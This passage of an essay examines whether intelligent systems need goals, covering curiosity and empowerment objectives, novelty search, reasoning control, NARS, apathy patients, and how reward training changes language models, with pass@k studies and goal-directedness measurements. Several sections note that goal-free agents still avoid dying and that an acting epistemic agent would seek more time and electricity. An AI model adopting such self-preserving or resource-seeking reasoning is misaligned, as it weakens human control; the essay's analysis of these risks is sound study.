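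Under Keller's own objective, the simulated fish first swims freely to learn a model of how water normally responds, which then stays fixed. During the experiment, the fish compares this model with what it is now learning, and earns reward when the mismatch rises above or falls below its recent average. Like the real fish, it alternated between effort and rest. The result suggests that animals use prior expectations about their surroundings when they explore, and the other objectives did not include such expectations. But Keller designed the objective to capture animal exploration and tested it on one rather simple behaviour, so it may not be a better way to explore in general.

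### Rewarding control or variety

Empowerment rewards an agent for being where its actions make a difference. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next few actions can carry about the state they lead to:

empowerment of s = maximum of I(actions; resulting state)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In the town of 100 cells, a car in the middle of open ground can reach four cells in one move, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves leave the car where it is, so there are only three results, or 1.58 bits. Random static gives no bits, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

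So empowerment avoids the noisy television, but it tends to end exploration. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues put an empowerment-seeking agent in a simulated building with four rooms and food in the corner of each. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and saw little else. When it controlled a cart with a pole on top, it held the pole upright and stayed in that position, from which it could do the most.

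Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prefer the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for doing as many different things as possible over its whole future:

value of s = expected sum of γ^t × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

- H(action) is how varied the agent's choice of action is at step t.
- H(next state) is how unpredictable the result of that action is.
- α and β set the importance of each.
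- γ, as before, gives later steps less weight.

With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, an agent that can always choose freely among four actions has a value of about 139. A dead agent can do only one thing, so its value is zero. The formula has no term for food or survival, but an agent that follows it will look after itself, because it has to stay alive to keep doing different things.

In the four rooms, this agent visited every cell unless the food supplied very little energy. When its own energy ran low, it went almost straight to the food. A comparison agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and another that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the building. In another simulation, the agent was a mouse that shared its space with a cat and one food source. It learned to lead the cat around an obstacle, then slip away to eat, going clockwise and anticlockwise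 about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 percent of the time.

This kind of agent can be active without trying to find anything out. On open ground without dangers or energy limits, its best policy is to move at random. When β is above zero, the agent is attracted to unpredictable results for their own sake. In a version of the building where one room moved agents about at random, these agents were drawn to that room. Those that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler at an enormous roulette table, who can place a different bet every time and never has a reason to leave.

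### The dark room

In active inference, the agent tries to reduce surprise rather than seek it out as a curious agent would. Surprise here is −log g(o), where g is the agent's target distribution over observations o. The dark-room problem is that an agent that did nothing else would apparently do best to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since each moment would be just like the one before.

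Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, replies that surprise depends on the kind of creature in the room. People expect to eat, see daylight and meet other people. If a day without food has a probability of one in a thousand under g, such a day carries about 10 bits of surprise, while an ordinary day carries almost none. A dark room is therefore very surprising to a person, though not to a creature that normally lives in one.

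The reply solves the original problem by building preferences into the agent's expectations. An accurate forecaster locked in the room would soon expect darkness and hunger. Friston's agent must keep expecting food despite the evidence, and act until it gets some, so its g is a goal mechanism.

In Moreno-Bote and colleagues' version, the room also contains water, food and shelter, so bodily expectations no longer give the agent a reason to leave. It might still leave if g included an expectation of variety, or because of the theory's separate term for information gained. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues doubt that the information term would have much effect. They prove, for one recent formulation that includes a term for exploration, that the best policy never needs to vary its actions. If the environment is deterministic and the agent looks indefinitely far ahead, with later steps counting for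 less, it behaves just like an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive. However, they are arguing for a rival theory, and their proof covers only this formulation.

### Dropping the objective

Pursuing a goal directly can prevent a system from finding what it needs to reach that goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in mazes. They evolved the neural networks that steered the robots, keeping some networks from each generation and making altered copies of them. In the ordinary version, the program favored robots that finished closest to the exit. The harder maze had dead ends near the exit, so the program bred robots that drove into them and stayed there, because reaching the exit required first moving farther away from it.

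Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit. It scored each robot by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots:

novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The neighbors included robots from the current generation and an archive of earlier ones. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there again earned a low score, so the program favored those that ended up somewhere new. Novelty search nearly always solved the harder maze, while the search for the exit rarely did.

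The result shows that distance to the exit was a bad guide in this maze. A planner with a map would also have a goal, but it would find the detour easily. Novelty search also benefited from Lehman and Stanley's choice to compare where the robots finished. If they had compared motor noise instead, the program might have bred robots that made thousands of different sounds without leaving the first corridor. The outer wall also limited the number of new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed it, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering away indefinitely, and both methods rarely succeeded.

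Lehman and Stanley still used the original goal to judge success, by checking whether a robot had reached the exit. They had removed that goal only from the selection of robots.

### Is curiosity a goal?

Most intrinsic objectives are goal mechanisms even though they specify no task, because they rank outcomes and the system acts on the ranking. An agent that seeks information ranks observations by how much it expects to learn from them, and an empowered agent ranks states by how much it could do from them. In novelty search, the goal mechanism is in the breeding program, which does the ranking, and the robots themselves may have only fixed responses.

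The curious game players are harder to classify because they were trained to maximise prediction error. During training, the whole system scored outcomes and adjusted its behaviour to get more of the surprising ones. A copy of the finished policy, run alone, might only map screens to joystick movements, and it would no longer change its behaviour as outcomes became predictable.

Some researchers use "goal" more narrowly. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of equally satisfying world states that an agent wants to bring about by its own action. Having a sandwich is a goal in this sense, but getting better at something or collecting ever more reward is not, because the agent can never finish. Moreno-Bote and colleagues similarly distinguish a single permanent objective, such as exploring, from the temporary goals that serve it, such as walking to a particular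 well. By either definition, a machine driven only by curiosity has an objective but need not start with any goals.

A machine that seeks sandwiches has a lasting preference about the world, while a curious machine may value a room highly on Monday and not at all on Tuesday, though nothing in the room has changed. But the narrower definition doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of machine. Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function can be rewritten as a set of hidden goals, with the reward depending on how close an action's result comes to the current goal. In one of their simulations, an agent rewarded only for looking at eye-catching things came to treat objects as targets to reach for.

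Agents without a task can still behave in the ways that make goals worrying. Neither the Breakout player nor the occupancy-seeking agent was rewarded for surviving. The Breakout player still avoided losing, because losing showed it little that was new, and the occupancy-seeking agent looked for food and kept away from danger because a dead agent can't do anything new.

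## Deciding what to think about and when to stop

A reasoner can draw endless valid conclusions from its beliefs, and nearly all of them are useless. Joining ten beliefs with "and", two or more at a time, gives 1,013 statements, such as "the shop is shut and it is Tuesday". So a reasoner has to choose which inference to make next and when to stop.

### Searching for a proof forwards and backwards

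A family register shows how much these choices matter. Ada had three daughters, each of them had three daughters, and so on for five generations. The register lists her 363 descendants, each with the name of her mother. Two rules define an ancestor:

1. If X is the mother of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y.
2. If X is an ancestor of Y, and Y is the mother of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z.

The task is to prove that Ada is an ancestor of Fay, who belongs to the fifth generation.

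A blind forward search applies the rules to everything it already has and records each new conclusion. It first finds 363 pairs of mothers and daughters, then 360 pairs of grandmothers and granddaughters, then 351, 324 and 243 pairs that are further apart. That makes 1,641 conclusions. Ada and Fay are in the last group, so the search takes at least 1,399 steps to reach them.

A backward search starts from the statement it has to prove, here that Ada is an ancestor of Fay. This is true if Ada is an ancestor of Fay's mother, and the register lists Eve as Fay's mother. Eve's mother is Dora, Dora's is Clara, Clara's is Beth, and Beth's is Ada, so the search needs five steps. If the family had ten generations, the backward search would need ten steps, while the forward search would have to draw 841,449 conclusions.

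Backward search is quick here because everyone has only one mother. If the register listed both parents, the search would branch in two at each generation and might have to check 62 people. A mathematical theorem may follow from many combinations of earlier results, so working backwards from it also means choosing which combination to try first.

Neither search ranks outcomes. The backward search starts from a target that somebody supplied, the statement about Ada and Fay, and then follows a fixed procedure, as Chapman's Blockhead did with the stack it had to copy. The forward search uses the target only to tell when it has finished. Without a target, it would continue until it had drawn every conclusion, or forever if the rules allowed infinitely many.

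DuncanSharpe, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can't do anything, even reason, without some way to choose among the infinitely many things it could do, and that this way of choosing defines its goal. A system does need a way to choose, and a fixed order is one, though it is a poor way to pick the next inference. But this definition of "goal" is so loose that even the blind forward search has one, namely to list relatives in order of distance.

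### When another step is worth its cost

A reasoner with limited time needs to know whether further thought is worthwhile. The standard answer in decision theory is to continue as long as the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost:

value of a step = V(after) − V(now) − cost

- V(now) is the expected value of the best choice the reasoner could make immediately.
- V(after) is the average value of the choice it would make after the step, over everything the step might reveal.
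- The cost is the time, energy or money that the step uses up.

Suppose a driver can reach the station by the main road in 30 minutes. The bridge road takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 50 if it is jammed, and each is equally likely. Without more information, she should take the main road, because the bridge road takes 35 minutes on average. Checking the traffic takes a minute. Half the time, she will learn that the bridge is clear and save ten minutes, so checking saves five minutes on average, or four after subtracting the minute it takes. Checking again right away would save nothing, so she should stop after the first check.

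Now suppose the bridge road takes either 40 minutes or 60. Checking still gives her one bit of information, but she will take the main road whatever she learns, so the check now has a value of minus one minute.

These values are in minutes because the driver wants to arrive soon. If she would rather see the river, she needs different values. If she wants nothing, no choice is better than any other, so there are no values to put in the formula. The loss from thinking longer is also undefined, because she loses something by thinking for another minute only if she could have used that minute better. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, similarly justify saving time and energy because it leaves more of both for later tasks.

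A reasoner can stop at a preset limit without estimating what more thinking would gain. In Steunebrink and colleagues' framework, a machine fails at a goal as soon as it uses more time or energy than the limit set for that goal. But whoever sets the limit has to consider what the answer is worth, or the machine may spend longer on a trivial question than on whether a bridge is safe.

The formula can't control every step of thought, because working out the value of a step is itself a step that takes time. If the driver had to calculate whether each calculation was worth doing, she would never set off. At some point she has to rely on a habit, such as always checking the traffic before a long drive. So even a reasoner with goals controls some of its thinking with fixed responses. But the habit is good because it has saved time on earlier trips.

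### A reasoner with desires

The computer scientist Pei Wang has designed a reasoning program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), in which preferences help direct thought. He assumes an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory. *The self-organization of goals* describes three kinds of task in NARS: judgments, from which it derives conclusions; questions, which it tries to answer; and goals, which are statements it tries to make true.

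To work on a goal, the program combines it with a belief and derives a smaller goal. Imagine a household robot that uses NARS and has two goals, that the laundry is dry and that the baby stays asleep:

1. The robot believes that running the dryer dries laundry, so it derives the goal of running the dryer.
2. It doesn't act on this yet. Instead, it raises the desire-value of "the dryer is running", which measures how desirable that would be in light of all the goals considered so far.
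3. It also believes that the dryer wakes the baby, so its second goal lowers the same desire-value.
4. Hanging the laundry on the line serves the first goal without harming the second. The desire-value of "the laundry is on the line" becomes high enough for NARS to adopt this as a goal and pursue it.

The second step prevents the robot from starting the dryer to serve one goal when doing so would spoil a more important one.

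A statement's desire-value is separate from its truth-value, which measures the evidence for it. The truth-value of "the dryer is running" depends on what the robot sees and hears. Its desire-value is the truth-value of the statement "a running dryer is desired". NARS can therefore calculate both the same way.

Concepts can have desire-values too, and these affect what the program thinks about. Wang wants NARS to prefer concepts it has strong feelings about, other things being equal. The robot would then spend more time thinking about the dryer and the washing line than about the colour of the curtains. Wang argues that a system with limited resources needs feelings of this kind, because they sum up its many reasons for liking or disliking something and let it respond quickly.

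NARS rarely finishes thinking about something before it stops. Wang holds that a system with limited knowledge and resources only ever achieves its goals partially. New goals keep arriving, and NARS drops the lowest-priority ones to make room. Time spent on one task is taken from the others, so even unrelated tasks compete.

The program can also keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it is gone. Once it derives a smaller goal, it handles that goal independently and doesn't permanently store the link to the original. If the family buys a silent dryer, the robot may still try to keep the washing line free. Wang calls this goal alienation, and he thinks it is inevitable in any truly intelligent system because tracking every link would take too many resources. He also credits it with much that people value, such as enjoying music for its own sake. But a system could keep the reasons for its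 most important goals and forget the rest, so his claim that limiting goal alienation would rule out intelligence is doubtful.

NARS shows how preferences can direct reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning needs them. NARS sends judgments and questions straight to the relevant concepts, and only goals go through the extra step with desire-values. If a user gave NARS only questions, it would still reason, and the questions would direct its reasoning.

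### Does thinking need the older brain?

Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta studies the brain to build intelligent machines, believes that intelligence and motivation come from different parts of the brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, he describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as the part most responsible for intelligence. He thinks it learns a model of the world, while older parts supply drives such as hunger and fear. He compares the model to a map, which shows how to get somewhere but doesn't provide a reason to go. Engineers could therefore copy the neocortex without the older drives, then give the machine whatever motivations they chose.

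Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of this. He also divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning with rewards. But he thinks rewards select thoughts as well as actions. People have a particular thought partly because they expected it to be more rewarding than the alternatives.

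His argument is about predictions that make themselves true. A brain can test the prediction "it will rain this afternoon" by waiting, but it can't test "I will now raise my arm" that way, because adopting the prediction moves the arm. Plans for thinking have the same problem. Someone stuck on a geometry problem might predict "I will try a simpler triangle" or "I will count the floor tiles", and either prediction comes true if they adopt it. So a brain that learned only by keeping its accurate predictions would have no reason to prefer the triangle, while one that also learned from reward would have a reason, because simpler triangles have helped it solve problems before.

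Byrnes concludes that a system without rewards might answer questions whose answers come to mind immediately, but would struggle to break a hard problem into parts, brainstorm or give up on dead ends. This was one reason he lost enthusiasm for building systems that only learn to predict, an approach he once had high hopes for. He still thinks it may be possible to manage without rewards.

Byrnes's argument applies only to predictions about one's own thoughts, and a prediction about what somebody else will think can be wrong. A system that read thousands of worked solutions could therefore learn that geometers often try a simpler case, then do the same when it faced a new problem. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to experiment in much this way, by imitating an expert. Such a system would borrow methods that people had adopted because they worked. Alternatively, developers can use reward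 to train a system to reason and then stop training it. Byrnes's argument therefore explains where good habits of thought come from better than it shows that a finished system needs rewards to use them.

### People who no longer start thoughts on their own

Some neurological patients keep their abilities but lose the drive to use them. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described their condition in 1981, according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*. Left alone, a patient may do nothing for hours without feeling bored. Mr. M stopped swimming and came within seconds of drowning, and he later told his family that he just hadn't wanted to swim any more.

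*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. Scans showed lesions on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. The patients had mild movement problems or none, and Laplane and colleagues found their intellectual capacities normal. They were inactive when left to themselves but became active when somebody stimulated them. Two of them also had repetitive behaviours that resembled compulsions, so they still did some things spontaneously. Doctors later presented 12 similar cases and found the same condition after wasp stings, carbon monoxide poisoning, lack of oxygen and injury.

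*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that patients with this condition typically describe their minds as empty when nobody is stimulating them, and that stimulation can completely reverse the deficit. One patient, a businessman who had become inert, could still play bridge at a high level when somebody prompted him.

Other descriptions are less clear-cut. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, a study of 13 patients, describes the deficit as only partially reversible and notes that only some patients experience an empty mind. An empty mind here means the patient reports no thoughts, so the patient could still have thoughts they fail to notice or remember. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, the condition often occurs with problems in planning and controlling behaviour, though some patients have no cognitive impairment. In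 long-term studies, patients did not significantly recover the ability to start actions on their own.

The evidence that intelligence can remain intact comes from the few purest cases, but these are enough to show that ability can survive the loss of self-started thought. A good bridge player has to remember which cards have been played, work out who holds the others and plan several tricks ahead. The businessman could apparently do all this, but he needed somebody else to get him started.

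The cases don't show that the patient could play bridge without a goal. The invitation to play gave him one, and choosing a good card then meant comparing what would happen with each, which his brain evidently could still do during a game. He had also learned to play, and to reason in general, over years in which he wanted things. To find out whether a mind can acquire such abilities without motivation, we would need to study someone who had never had any, and these patients once did.

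Several studies have investigated what the damage removes. In *Disconnecting force from money*, patients with basal ganglia damage squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and in the other, they could win money by squeezing. Because of the damage, how hard they squeezed did not depend on the money they could win. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one profoundly apathetic patient with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia. The patient was insensitive to reward in tests of decisions about eye movements, and dopamine treatment reversed this.

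The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois suggest that the damage blocks a signal that helps the front of the brain select thoughts and behaviours. As *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* explains, the patient would still react emotionally to a situation, but the link between a reward and the behaviour that earns it would be weaker. Such a patient would have only part of a goal mechanism, because they could find one outcome better than another without acting to bring it about. Levy and Dubois's suggestion fits Byrnes's view that the same machinery selects thoughts and actions. But the evidence about reward comes from grip-squeezing and eye-movement tasks, and we can't assume that reasoning works the same way.

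### Thinking for the sake of truth

A person can trace Ada's family without caring about it, so perhaps a reasoner could do without preferences about the world. It might follow a fixed rule instead, or look for the truth.

With unlimited time, a reasoner that tries every inference in turn will eventually reach any conclusion that follows. With limited time, it would run out before finding the ones it needed among the 841,449 conclusions about a ten-generation family. More selective rules do better. A reasoner could start with its newest observation, prefer short conclusions, or follow up anything that contradicts what it expected. Following up contradictions would work well for the heating pump. But a reasoner that always started with its newest observation would stop thinking about the pump when the doorbell rang, and one that preferred short conclusions would put off any proof that required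 a long one. Like the fixed responses that guide a robot, each rule works only on certain kinds of problems.

A search for truth is more flexible. A system has a purely epistemic goal if it ranks only states of its own knowledge, such as how much it knows or how accurate its beliefs are. The system still has a goal mechanism, but it doesn't have to rank states of the outside world, such as rain over sunshine.

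Truth alone isn't enough to select thoughts, though. All 1,641 conclusions about Ada's family are true. A system designed to collect as many true beliefs as possible could do so most easily by joining old ones with "and". Information gain, which some curious agents use to choose observations, can't select thoughts either. Every fact about who is whose ancestor already follows from the register and the two rules, so in information theory a proof adds zero bits to the register, however long it takes to find.

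Steunebrink and colleagues use a better measure, which rewards a machine in proportion to how fast it shortens its description of what it has observed. Suppose a log covers 1,000 evenings, and the hall light and the pump were both on for a random half of them and both off for the rest. Recording the light and the pump separately takes 2,000 bits. A machine that detects that they always match needs only 1,000 bits, plus a few to state the rule. Joining two entries with "and" saves no bits. So this measure favors general laws over trivia without involving any preference about the house.

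However, it gives the machine no reason to prefer laws that matter to anyone. Byrnes suspects that a machine with only a curiosity drive might go on finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds forever, while ignoring people and technology. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he and Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, disagree about how much information a window view of a river without boats or animals still offers someone who has looked at it for three years. Cannell thinks it offers a significant amount, because the light and weather keep changing. Byrnes thinks it offers almost none, and points out that the value of information depends on a person's goals and what they already know. Someone who lives on the bank wants to know whether the river will flood, but a machine that only compresses its observations might learn more, by its own measure, from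 the ripples.

A purely epistemic goal also doesn't provide a natural place to stop, because there is nearly always another pattern to find. Steunebrink and colleagues avoid this by giving the machine work to do. It sets aside no time for exploring while it works on a user's goals. It explores when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to achieve them, provided someone is there to supervise. If nobody is there, it disconnects from the outside world, processes stored events and compresses what it knows. A machine with only the epistemic goal would have no work to return to, so it would continue until it ran out of patterns, time or electricity. If it could also act, it would have a reason to secure more time and electricity, and would then have preferences about the world.

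## Language models: prediction first, goals added by training

In the first stage of training a language model, developers collect an enormous amount of writing and train a neural network to predict each word from the words before it. The network's predictions can't change the text it is predicting.

### Predicting the next word

At each point, the network reads the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the network to lower this loss:

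loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(word t | all earlier words), for t = 1 to T

T is the number of words. A word adds zero bits to the total if the network was certain of it and one bit if the network gave it a probability of 1/2, with another bit each time the probability halves. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would add 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, the same as for a choice between four equally likely words.

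This formula doesn't rank outcomes in the world. A report that everyone survived a flood gets the same loss as a report that everyone drowned, if the two are equally easy to predict. The network also can't influence what it has to predict, because people wrote the text before training began.

That changes when people use the model. A program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so each word affects what comes later. A system trying to get a low loss would now steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated forever. But training scored the network only on text that people had already written, so it never rewarded steering.

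Developers call a model with only this training a base model, and it is the broadest goal-free candidate anyone has built. Chapman's Blockhead, by contrast, could only copy stacks of blocks. To predict text well, a network has to learn something about whatever the text describes, from chess positions to the symptoms of measles, and it does so without anyone giving it a task. Its training objective is free of goals in the relevant sense, but it is harder to tell whether training has produced something inside the network that ranks outcomes.

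### A goal in the prompt

A base model can produce goal-directed text because people with goals wrote much of what it learned from. Suppose the prompt is a travel forum post whose writer says she is at the old mill, the southern bridge is closed, and she has to reach the station by nine. The likely continuation is a route over the northern bridge, since people who answer such posts usually try to help. If she writes "hospital" instead of "station", the likely directions change.

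The model estimates the probability of an answer given a situation and a stated goal, so it copies people's mistakes as well as their competence. If a third of the people who answer such posts would send the driver to the closed bridge, an accurate predictor will do the same a third of the time, while a planner with the same knowledge of the town never would.

The goal also lasts only as long as the text requires it. Given the record of a chess game, the model continues it for both players without favoring either, writing a move that helps White and then one that helps Black.

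This doesn't settle whether a goal mechanism is at work while the model writes. The model can repeat a memorised answer without one. But finding a good move in a game position that nobody has reached before, like choosing a good first turn on an unfamiliar map, requires something that reflects where each option leads. A novelist can work out how a thief would get into a house without wanting to rob it. A predictor might similarly compare outcomes on behalf of a character, and stop when it is no longer writing that character.

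### Training on outcomes

Most developers add further training in which the model does receive a score for results. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check. The model writes an answer y to a problem x, and the reward r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the average reward:

J = average of r(x, y), over problems x and the model's own answers y

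This objective ranks the model's outputs by how they turn out, which the next-word loss never did.

A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model gets a problem right one time in a hundred, all eight answers are wrong in 92 percent of groups.

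So reward can strengthen only behavior the model already produces now and then. It is unclear how much of the finished model's ability comes from reward and how much the model had before reward training.

### What reward adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, investigated this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. They took n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and used the estimate:

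pass@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if one of ten attempts is correct, a random selection of five has a 50 percent chance of including it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems in mathematics, and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives the percentage that the model solved:

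| Steps of reward training | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The reward-trained model did far better with one attempt, but the base model did slightly better with 256. Given many attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 competition, another reward-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved. The base model's success doesn't seem to be due to lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its working on the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25.

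They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Further imitation training, this time on a stronger model's written solutions, did enable a model to produce solutions it couldn't before.

If this is right, the knowledge in these models comes mostly from predicting text. But the base model's 67 percent depends on somebody picking the right answer out of 256 attempts. With one attempt, it is right a tenth of the time. Reward training gets the model to do part of that selection itself.

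Later work mostly agrees. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released, reward-trained models with the versions they started from, which had already learned to reason at length. Every test limits how much a model may write, and when the limit was tight, 82 percent of the change in score came from whether the model finished in time. On problems where the reward-trained models had an advantage at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting models improved from 44 percent to 80 percent when Yang allowed them 64,000. The reward-trained models were right more often when there was room to finish. Problems that the starting models had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, and of 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved, only 3.5 percent held up when Yang checked them.

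Reward also taught the models, by trial and error, when to stop thinking. Those trained under a short limit learned to write less, and those trained under a long one often wrote more.

Reward training can improve a model while changing few of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model that solved 10 percent of 120 hard competition problems on one attempt with a reward-trained version that solved 19.3 percent. They let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain by itself. The trained model usually started that way and wrote much longer answers.

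It also wrote "Wait" about 19 times as often as the base model, which is usually a sign that it is checking its work. But inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of its later choices. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that reward teaches a mind which thoughts are worth having at a given moment, since checking well involves knowing when to check.

The newest result, from *What Broke & Why* (2026), is similar. Reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points when the model had one attempt, but lowered the score from 66.7 to 63.3 percent when it had 64 attempts.

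Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that reward can do more when a model can use tools. They gave a model a search engine and questions that need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the base model answered 77 questions out of 100 and the reward-trained version answered 81. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems answered 73.

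The gain over the base model is weak evidence. The reward-trained model answered five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model answered. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, because the reward-trained model answered nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Zhai and colleagues found that the model improved mainly in how it used what it had retrieved, and much less in what it searched for.

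Longer training may also matter. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a study called ProRL contends that prolonged reward training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts, for base models from three families. But in its method, a teacher helps with problems at the edge of the model's ability before reward consolidates what the model has learned, so the new ideas may come from the teacher. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect of reward depends on the task, sharpening a model's choices where the base model already succeeds and possibly producing new behaviour near the limit of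 what it can do.

Reward can create ability in some cases, as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, with no human games to imitate. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because there are so many possible texts, and nearly all those far from what the base model would write are nonsense. The comparisons with base models have also been limited to fairly small models, up to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial models, whose base versions are not public.

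### Long tasks

Even if reward only makes a model more reliable, that can determine whether it completes a long task. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, the model would need about 38,000 attempts on average to finish once. It could already do the task in the sense that pass@k measures, but in practice it would almost never finish.

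Models have become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for the strongest model METR had measured by May 2026. Reward training expanded greatly in those years and may have contributed, but developers also used more computing power and better data for next-word training, let models think for longer before answering, and improved the scaffolds around them. METR tests finished systems, so its figures can't separate these causes. Isolating the effect of reward training would require testing pairs of models on tasks that last for hours, where the models in each pair differ only in that training. The pass@k studies compare such pairs, but mostly on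 problems that fit into one answer.

Systems that complete long tasks may be more than just reliable. In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, claimed that the ability to do such tasks goes together with "wanting" things in a behavioural sense, meaning that the system keeps turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way. He made no claim about feelings or about what the system is like inside.

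Soares argues that the world is large and full of surprises, so no plan for a long task survives unchanged. Someone organising a wedding may find that the hall has flooded, the caterer has gone out of business and the trains are on strike. A fixed list of steps would fail at the first of these problems, and the wedding goes ahead only if somebody keeps finding ways around them. Soares would therefore find it very surprising if an AI began to succeed at long tasks in unfamiliar conditions without also beginning to want things, in his sense of the word.

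Paul Christiano, another researcher, objected that this sort of wanting may be harmless. If a model wants something only in the sense that it proposes good strategies for achieving it when asked, and adapts them to obstacles, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Worries about AI usually concern wants that people can't control. Soares's argument doesn't show that a model which steers stubbornly towards a wedding on one occasion will want anything afterwards.

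It also doesn't prove that there is a goal mechanism, since Blockhead gets past obstacles without comparing outcomes. But fixed responses like Blockhead's work badly against obstacles that no designer foresaw, which are common in long tasks. Soares's claim is therefore persuasive about the system that does the task, while it is doing it. That system may include a scaffold or a person as well as the model.

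### Measuring goal-directedness

Success at a task depends on ability as well as effort, so a low score may only show that a model isn't very capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

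GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

- R is the model's average result on a task.
- R₀ is the average result of acting at random.
- R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities, which they estimated by testing it on each part of the task separately.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has an error of around 10 percent, so it helps to measure each block several times. A random tower averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

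Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task and subtask 30 times for three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output included a note that it should probably measure them several times. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

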